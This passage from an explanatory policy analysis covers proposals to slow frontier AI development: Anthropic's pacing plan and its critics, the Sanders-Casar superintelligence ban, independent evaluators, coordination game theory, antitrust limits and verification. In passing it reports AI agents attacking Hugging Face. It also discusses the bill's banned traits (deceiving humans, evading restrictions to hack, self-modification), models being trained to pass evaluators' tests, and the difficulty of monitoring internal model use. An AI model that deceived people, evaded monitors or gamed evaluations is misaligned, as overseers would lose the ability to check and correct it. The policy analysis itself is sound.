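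Amodei wrote in November that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". In a reply that Hot Air reproduces, Sacks cited new evidence, a draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted in October. The draft defined a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. By Sacks's figures, today's frontier models use about 10^27, a hundred times more, and the laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26.

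The draft's low, fixed threshold supports Sacks's argument on this point, because it could burden smaller rivals, and a company worried only about the most dangerous models would set the threshold near the frontier and let it rise over time. The actual burden would depend on the accompanying exemptions, and Anthropic has long pointed to exemptions for small developers in the laws it has backed.

The duties in the bill matter as much as its reach. *AI #191*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, calls the draft similar to the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, but weaker. That doesn't fit the capture theory well, because light duties would do little to keep competitors out. Since the draft would also override certain state laws, it looks more like a company seeking mild rules for itself. That would be ordinary lobbying rather than a cartel, but still hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays.

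A company's behavior when it is ahead is also informative, since that is when it has the most to lose by waiting. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. If his account of the lead is right, a company concerned only with its position would have had little reason to hold the model back. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term.

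The choice of inspectors would be another sign. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and critics fear that a law requiring evaluators would in practice require evaluators friendly to Anthropic. A company that wanted friendly inspectors would resist letting an agency choose and pay them. Amodei's law would also allow private evaluators with a government licence, so the risk of friendly inspectors depends largely on who could get one.

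The next bill Anthropic supports will therefore reveal more about its motives than either essay. The relevant provisions are a threshold near 10^27 that rises with the frontier, audit fees that grow with a company's size, and a limit that lets followers catch up while the leader waits. Anthropic would lose something from each of them, and a company that wanted the law mainly for protection would try to remove them.

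## The case for taking the decision away from the companies

Huang and Sacks think Amodei's programme would restrain AI too much or in the wrong way. Other critics agree that AI needs restraint, often more than Amodei proposes, but don't want the people who build it to set the limits.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, made this argument five days after the September essay. He agrees with Amodei that a race for profit makes the dangers worse, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But he predicts that Anthropic will revise any of its proposals that conflict with its interests, and he thinks commerce already comes first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic sold its shares on schedule in November, but it also postponed a training run, which one would not expect from Karpf's account.

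Amodei had asked in June for a government power to block models, so Karpf overstated his case when he also wrote in September that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Karpf's stronger argument is that companies shouldn't shape the rules that will govern them. The best example came in October. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, the draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted that month would have let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic harm, Common Dreams reports. A month later, Amodei's essay proposed an agency that could act without showing imminent danger. Bullock called the essay very good but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws.

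Karpf would start with existing laws. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. This has the advantage of not needing Congress. The commission can also treat a company's broken promise to consumers as deception, which might make some public pledges riskier to abandon. But it mostly acts after something has gone wrong, and it has no power to license a training run.

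### What makes an inspector independent

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that evaluators can be independent if the company they evaluate chooses them and grants them access. Her doubt would apply even to honest evaluators, because depending on the company for access gives them a reason to avoid a dispute that would end the evaluation.

Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replied that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it, and that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. He thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

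Congress responded in 2002 by changing who controls auditors. The table compares the current American rules for auditors and bank supervisors with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | Bank supervisor | Auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | A government agency | A committee of outside directors | Anthropic |
| Who pays them? | The agency, often from fees that banks must pay | The company | METR, mainly from donations |
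| What can they publish? | Very little, since most findings are confidential | An opinion on the accounts | Their findings, with narrow redactions |
| Who can dismiss them? | Only the agency | The same committee, and the company must announce it | Anthropic, by ending their access |
| What can they do about a bad finding? | Order changes or seek a fine | Refuse to approve the accounts | Tell the public |

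METR does better than either of the others on publication, and better than an auditor on pay. Its weakness is that Anthropic appointed it and can dismiss it. Andersen is a poor comparison, because METR had no consulting fees to protect. But METR could lose the access that its work at Anthropic depends on. OpenAI's four assessors are in an even weaker position, because OpenAI also approves many of the people they may talk to.

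A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked greatly affects how truthfully they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how researchers and the state regulator changed these rules for a randomly selected group of factories. In that group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of rechecking, but AI evaluators could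 adopt all of the changes.

Pay creates a second problem, according to Karpf. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn something similar, he expects the money to come from funders who have also invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company they inspect. Bank supervision has the same difficulty, since supervisors earn much less than many bankers. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised, and AI evaluators could accept the same restriction. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed a rule against working at two companies at once, but that rule protects trade secrets and does little for independence.

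Legal authority isn't enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open warnings against it, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not acted forcefully enough. Those supervisors met nearly every condition in the table. An AI agency could likewise find problems at a frontier company and be slow to act on them.

Evaluators also need some privacy from the company. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of proprietary AI systems, argues that without this privacy it is hard to trust evaluators' independence or results. A company that can watch an evaluator's tests could train its model to pass them, perhaps without intending to cheat, making later results less informative. Both companies considered having their own employees watch the evaluators, which would protect the companies' secrets but reduce the evaluators' privacy.

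It is unclear who could do all this work. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that rising computing costs and the speed of development were putting pressure on outside testers, just as models were becoming harder to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, credible oversight of them, and clear liability rules. It also proposes graded levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The lowest level would be the baseline for all frontier AI, and the next would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

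A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, would help by creating a market for independent verification. Outside experts would judge whether companies' safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, and the demand would draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into the field. That would probably ease the shortage. But Gujarat already had a market for auditors, and they competed for customers who wanted favorable results. A market for AI verification would need rules to keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

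### The Sanders-Casar bill

Even with independent inspectors, companies could still build ever more capable AI as long as they passed inspection. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban the most capable kind. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, and introduced it on 23 September. In a 2025 statement, prominent scientists and public figures had asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the bill also sets out what a ban would cover and how the government would enforce it.

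The bill defines superintelligence in two ways (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A system counts if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. The version described in an early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also have banned systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks.

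The narrower wording matters less than it seems to, because the bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

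- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and it would count use solely within a company as deployment. It would therefore have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

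A separate pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would stop work on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had published clear rules. Sacks criticised the same threshold, which is far below the level of today's frontier models, in the draft Anthropic's lobbyists promoted. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval again before releasing a model to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

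Company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, as could individuals with no connection to a company. The sponsors compare this with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit its assets and intellectual property or receive what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company.

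*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already sell. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list of banned traits. Casar says the bill would not stop all AI, and Tom's Guide thinks it wouldn't ban every existing chatbot. That may be what the sponsors intend, but the text as *Reason* quotes it suggests that the bill would ban at least the leading models. The ban on "deceiving humans" is especially broad, because a fairly simple chatbot can do it.

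*Reason* also complains that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and that it criminalizes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The second complaint has some merit, since developers can't always predict which abilities a model will acquire in training. The sponsors might answer that this unpredictability is why the bill covers recklessness, since an executive who starts a huge training run without knowing what it will produce is putting everyone else at risk.

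Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Some people who worry about superintelligence have withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

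Casar seems willing to settle for less. In November he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone would be a priority and might win some Republican votes. That would bring him closer to Amodei, who also thinks full recursive self-improvement would be dangerous, though Amodei prefers his waiting period to the ban Casar wants until people have better control of AI.

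### Whether pacing only postpones the danger

Sanders explained his preference for a ban by saying that a driver heading for a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal". If superintelligence itself is the danger, a company that builds it two years later only postpones the danger by two years.

Amodei answers that researchers would use those years to make AI safer. Sanders's comparison leaves this out, because a cliff is just as dangerous whenever the car reaches it.

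The comparison is a stronger argument against the waiting period. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety group CivAI, thinks Amodei's rules would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Lifland's projections support him, since they show the waiting period causing only short delays. Yoon's criticism is weaker against Amodei's capability thresholds, because an agency that set strict requirements could hold a company at a threshold for years. The threshold would amount to a ban if nobody ever learned to meet the requirements.

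That would require an agency able to tell safe models from dangerous ones. Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can do this, and warn that Amodei's law might produce "safety-washing", with companies carrying on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The Sanders-Casar bill has the same weakness once its pause ends, because the new department would also approve models one at a time. Even the permanent ban needs someone to recognise when a model is about to surpass people. Only the pause avoids the problem, because it depends on a count of computing operations.

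Amodei's whole programme depends on the assumption that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that, apart from economic and social effects, good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But Amodei needs safeguards to do the same for systems much more capable than their makers, and experience with weaker models can't establish that they will.

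Mowshowitz wants what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators must give their regulator one before they run a reactor. In industries that can kill large numbers of people, the burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to build. Amodei could fairly reply that nobody has shown powerful AI can't be safe either, but he accepted part of that burden when he proposed that companies assess their risks and meet requirements before going further.

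Mowshowitz doubts written risk assessments partly because of Anthropic's own record. He notes that the company prepared one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, a transparency law, and kept another as its own policy. He thinks the company will give the government one document and use a different one "for real" if it has to. A law can require less than a company's policy covers, so having two documents isn't evidence of deceit, but it shows that a regulator could receive a complete, truthful report and still not see the rules that people inside the company follow.

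### What the companies can say in reply

The companies' best argument is that they can act faster than legislators. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal systems 33 days after promising it, while the Sanders-Casar bill has remained in committee since September. Amodei doesn't consider self-regulation a complete solution, so he and Karpf agree that there should be a law and disagree mostly about who should influence it.

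A company can also abandon a voluntary step as quickly as it took it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists earlier promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to stop or pause development if safety fell behind, and says none of the three took meaningful steps to keep them. This criticism is unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training in August, but OpenAI alone decided when the danger had passed.

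The companies' other reply is that an American ban would not bind anyone else. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help, and would use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built abroad. The plan's weak point is timing, because the pause would start at once but an agreement could take years, and Amodei thinks the American lead over China is shorter than that. Britain also has a bill against superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. But it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law.

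### Whether voluntary action heads off a law

Some critics fear that a sincere endorsement could do harm by making legislation seem less urgent. Economists have studied this possibility in other industries. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models polluting firms and the people their pollution affects. The firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Those people then decide whether to take on the high expense of organising and lobbying for a law.

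Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose a strict law would be worth $10 million to the people living near some factories, and campaigning for it successfully would cost them $4 million, leaving a net gain of $6 million. If the factories voluntarily clean up enough to give them $6 million of benefit, the law would add only $4 million, which is what the campaign would cost. The neighbours then gain nothing by campaigning, so they don't, and the factories avoid the stricter law. If campaigning cost $8 million, a clean-up worth only $2 million would be enough.

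In this model, voluntary action prevents a law but can leave both firms and the public better off. How much the public gains depends on how easily it could organise. Maxwell and colleagues tested this by comparing releases of toxic chemicals across American states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more in states where membership was higher.

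The bargain looks worse for AI. Factories had to report their toxic releases, so people could see roughly what they were getting from the bargain, and a factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep it. But nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the company follows its 14-day waiting period, and it could drop the rule once Congress lost interest.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how a promise can fail when nobody enforces it. The industry's American trade association adopted the programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members had to sign up to codes of good practice, but for years the association neither required outside checks nor expelled firms that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 American chemical facilities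 from 1987 to 1996 and compared members' toxic releases with those of similar non-members. The industry became cleaner overall, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, firms could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

Firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which tried to correct for this, found that the programme raised members' pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants but cut their accidents by roughly two-thirds. One explanation is that a firm pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its pollution. If AI companies respond similarly, voluntary measures should do more to prevent embarrassing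 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face than to reduce dangers that fall mainly on everyone else.

Neither study examined endorsements, which demand much less of a company than cleaning up a factory and so should do less to satisfy the public. In September 2026, endorsements also gave supporters of a law something to quote. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", letting them build more advanced products would be irresponsible. He introduced his bill 11 days after Amodei's essay, so the leaders' support for pacing evidently didn't persuade him that a law was unnecessary.

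## Can competing companies slow down together?

Without a law requiring it, AI companies will slow down together only if each chooses to, and some supporters and opponents of pacing doubt they will. Amodei asked for industry-wide coordination because he didn't want Anthropic to slow down alone. Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, expected coordination to fail. "There's no way these companies are going to measurably back off," he said, according to Asianet Newsable. He compared the likely slowdown to going from 200 miles per hour to 195, and cited the race with China and the "prisoner's dilemma".

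### Why racing pays

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose two AI companies must each choose between pacing and racing. The table gives invented scores for one company, and the other's scores follow the same pattern.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 4 | 0 |
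| Company races | 5 | 2 |

If its rival slows down, a company scores 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If its rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing scores higher either way, so both companies race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't change these scores unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

An executive can believe that AI is dangerous, sincerely want everyone to slow down, and still keep building. Suppose he thinks that racing carries a 25% chance of a disaster that would leave his company with nothing, and that pacing together carries no such risk. The risk lowers the average value of racing alone to 3.75, so he would rather pace if he were sure his rival would too. But if his rival is going to race anyway, racing is worth 1.5 to him and pacing alone is still worth 0, so he races.

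Penalties can change the choice. Suppose evaluators sometimes catch a company that races while its rival paces, and the risk of punishment cuts the average score for racing alone from 5 to 3. Let p be the probability that the rival paces:

- Pacing earns 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p.
- Racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

Pacing is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, or when p is above two-thirds. The company's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. Public endorsements could be useful even if they aren't binding, because a company that hears its rivals agree may raise its estimate of p. They would have been useless in the original game, where racing was the better choice whatever the rival did.

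If the penalty cut the score for racing alone only to 4, pacing would never be the better choice, while a cut to 1 would lower the required probability to 40%. More competitors make cooperation harder. If a company has four rivals that decide independently, and one racer is enough to ruin the agreement, each rival must be about 90% likely to pace before the chance that all four do so reaches two-thirds. Zuckerberg's refusal in September therefore matters more than it would if the agreement could work without one company.

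A voluntary agreement also offers no protection once everyone has broken it, which is why the example has no penalty when both companies race. A law could fine both. With the same expected penalty of 2, a company whose rival raced would earn 0 whether it raced or paced. Pacing would then never leave it worse off, whatever its rival did. This is probably the best argument for Amodei's move from coordination in September to legislation in November.

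### What evaluators would have to catch

The chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must equal 2 to lower the score for racing alone from 5 to 3. If evaluators catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be 4. If they catch one in ten, it must be 20, and bad publicity would hardly be enough. Evaluators need to detect unreported training runs, computing power above the agreed limit, and the use of a new model to develop its successor too early.

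Cheating also has to be detected quickly. Companies decide again every few months whether to race, which helps cooperation because a company that races now can expect its rivals to race later. In the example, if rivals would respond to cheating by racing from then on, cheating stops being worthwhile, even with no penalty, once a company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds instead of one, the company must value each round at least about 58% as much as the one before. A company that expected recursive self-improvement to give it a permanent lead might not care about later rounds at all.

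Munster's dilemma therefore describes companies with no inspectors and little concern for the future. It doesn't fully fit the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic postponed a training run without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. Pacing alone evidently wasn't worth 0 to the company, at least for six weeks. But a slowdown of a year or two would be a much greater sacrifice, and Anthropic hasn't offered to do that alone.

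### The antitrust problem

An agreement firm enough to change these incentives might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this to mean only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects (the per se rule). They judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms (the rule of reason).

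Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from an American law firm, warns that a court could see pacing as an agreement to restrict output, which usually falls under the per se rule. The wording and structure of the deal would matter. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" would look much worse than a plan to pay for safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. But the legally safer plan includes no promise to slow down, so the companies would still have the same incentive to race.

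The companies would presumably argue that slowing down protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would encourage poor work and endanger the public. The Court held that Congress chose competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition is harmful. It refused to make an exception for the dangers of bad engineering, because exempting every dangerous product or service would have made the law largely ineffective.

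Amodei makes much the same argument as the engineers, that commercial pressure can make dangerous work more dangerous. The engineers were protecting their fees, while he wants rivals to limit a technology that could harm people who never bought it, but the 1978 ruling leaves courts little room to consider that difference.

Antitrust experts disagree about how far competitors can legally cooperate on safety. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from a panel assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. One member thought the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the panel opposed a special exemption but wanted government guidance.

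David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition. He also thinks the law protects them as ancillary restraints, meaning limits a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. For example, companies that test models together might agree not to release one until the joint test ends. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies should have presented their plan roughly this way, with slower releases as a result of shared safety procedures. He said that by asking for a slowdown first, they had backed themselves into a corner.

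AI companies that agreed on a common safety standard could end up agreeing not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The US Justice Department accused American carmakers in 1969 of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and settled the case without a trial. An antitrust authority that blocked a similar agreement among AI companies would be protecting safety as well as competition.

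### The September lawsuit and the officials' answer

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs cite the replies to Amodei's essay and, as an earlier sign of coordination, the July letter's reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to all the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

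The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, because courts don't infer one just from competitors behaving alike. The leaders' replies contained no limit on speed and no date, and Musk said that research would hardly slow. This vagueness helps the companies in court, but it also gives the public less reason to believe that the leaders meant their endorsements or that the companies are slowing down. Google's releases that autumn would also make it harder to show that Gemini subscribers lost anything.

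Amodei anticipated the legal problem in September, when he asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani). By 7 October companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Anyone who supports letting companies discuss dangers without fear of legal action has good reason to hesitate over an exemption that would let them agree on how fast to compete.

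Officials were sceptical of either kind of antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, said any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, ruled out any exemption. The press article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" but accepted that safety talks could go ahead with the right structure.

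Kanter is probably right about most safety work. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and the same reasoning would cover warnings about a flaw in a model or a new way of misusing it. Mondaq points out that this precedent doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates, training investment or the pace of development, which are much closer to what they compete on. Companies can already cooperate on a lot of safety work without an exemption, but the two-company example requires them to agree on speed.

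Embedded evaluators create little antitrust risk if each company hosts them independently. The risk could return if an evaluator who worked at several companies told each one how fast the others were moving, because competitors can collude through a go-between. Reporting only whether a company had kept to a limit set by law would be safer.

### Lawful ways to agree

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room to coordinate than the dispute over exemptions suggests. The table compares five ways they could do so.

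| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it expects to challenge a specific plan | Does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research, and lower damages if the companies notify the government | Generally does not cover limits on members' other research |
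| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | An antitrust defence for an agreement the president approves | Requires a threat to national defence |
| New exemption | Whatever protection Congress chooses | Congress must pass it |
| Law that sets the pace | Companies obey a public rule and need no private agreement | Congress must pass it |

A business review letter is the easiest of these to obtain, and the Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance as well. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer. New guidelines may not help with pacing, however. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed a 25% market-share threshold for joint research, and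 the leading AI companies together would almost certainly exceed it.

Section 708 is the most interesting existing law because it was written for rivals who need to coordinate in an emergency. The president must find that conditions may directly threaten national defence, and the attorney general must find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement then have a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The first Trump administration used Section 708 in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate on medical equipment during the pandemic.

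Congress designed the Defense Production Act to help the country produce what it needs for defence, so using it to slow production would be new. A lawyer could argue that preventing an attack by uncontrolled AI agents is national defence too. But the president would have to agree, and in September Trump called the idea that AI could take over the world a "hoax".

Informal approval from the White House would not be enough to protect companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and held that they had no immunity even if officials had known and tacitly approved. By the same logic, the White House Accord probably wouldn't protect its signatories if they used it to agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

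A law that sets the pace is the clearest way to avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't making a deal with its competitors. Companies can also lobby together for such a law without violating the Sherman Act. Antitrust law is therefore a much bigger obstacle to the voluntary coordination that Amodei wanted while legislators were working than to his November proposal.

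### What anyone can check

According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that coordination could limit the computing power used for training, the training runs themselves, or the use of AI to improve AI. The last is the hardest to observe and may matter most.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power fairly well because large data centres are visible in satellite images and use a lot of electricity. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a limit on total computing power would be easier to check than a limit on training.

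A large training run is hard to hide from an evaluator inside the company who has access to the computing cluster's records. By Sacks's figures, training a frontier model takes about 10^27 computing operations. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 116 days for the run. An experiment a thousand times smaller would take the same cluster less than three hours.

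A limit on large training runs would still allow small experiments, which researchers use to find better training methods. A company could respect the limit for six months, test hundreds of ideas, and then start a much better run on the day the limit ended, which would undo some of the delay. To prevent this, an agreement would have to restrict ordinary research as well, which would require far more intrusive inspection and would block some safety work.

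Internal use of models is even harder to police. A log can show that a researcher asked a model to rewrite some code, but usually not whether that code will make the next model safer or more capable. An evaluator who can read the code and question the team could often tell, which is a strong argument for employee-like access. Even then, someone could apply what they learned from a restricted model without leaving a record.

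METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress shows that insiders can at least measure large changes. They would have much more trouble measuring Munster's drop from 200 to 195, a change of 2.5%, because research doesn't proceed at a steady rate. Evaluators would do better with limits that a company either keeps or breaks, such as no training run above a certain size before a certain date.

The tools for checking whether countries are keeping to agreed limits are less developed. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the July letter's case for pacing automated AI research and recommended that national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises the recommendations, says the purpose is to enable agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". Better tools would be useful even to someone who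 opposes a slowdown today, because without them no government could be confident that others were keeping to one later.

### Holding back research or holding back release

Release dates are the easiest thing to check, so a natural place to start might be an agreement to withhold models from the public, which is roughly what Musk expected of a slowdown. This would give companies time to improve their safeguards against misuse.

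The three-month wait before release would do much less about recursive self-improvement. If a company finishes a model in January and uses it for research from then on, but doesn't sell it until April, the wait doesn't delay the next model. It might even bring the next model forward. Suppose the company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research. If holding back the new model reduces demand enough to move a third of the customer-serving chips to research, the research share rises by half, to 60%.

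The difference mattered less when AI contributed little to AI research, because a company then gained most from a new model by selling it. Today a company can gain a great deal from a model it never sells. A long gap between internal use and release also means that the public, independent researchers and perhaps the government know less about the most capable systems. Thousands of outsiders look for faults in a model after its release, but only employees and a few evaluators may examine it while it is used internally.

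Delaying a model's release can still slow research, though the effects take time. Sales pay for computing power, so a company that withheld its models for long enough would have less money for research. Competitors also couldn't train their own models on the outputs of the withheld models, which could slow the companies that are behind.

In November, Anthropic paused general releases and delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Delaying internal deployment directly affects research, as would the proposed waiting period. Amodei also said that postponing pretraining let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The figure doesn't measure how serious the problems were, but it does show how the company used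 the time.

The more useful limits are therefore harder to verify. A pact on release dates would be easy to verify, but it would let the research loop continue. It might also be the easiest target for an antitrust lawsuit, because subscribers would immediately lose access to a better product. A pact on internal research would address Amodei's main fear, but verifying it would depend on evaluators whose access is new and, at OpenAI, still limited.

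### How much room the American lead leaves

The discussion so far concerns companies under American law. Amodei's proposal also depends on slowing down Chinese companies, by agreement or through export controls. The Indian Express describes China as the biggest obstacle to the proposal.

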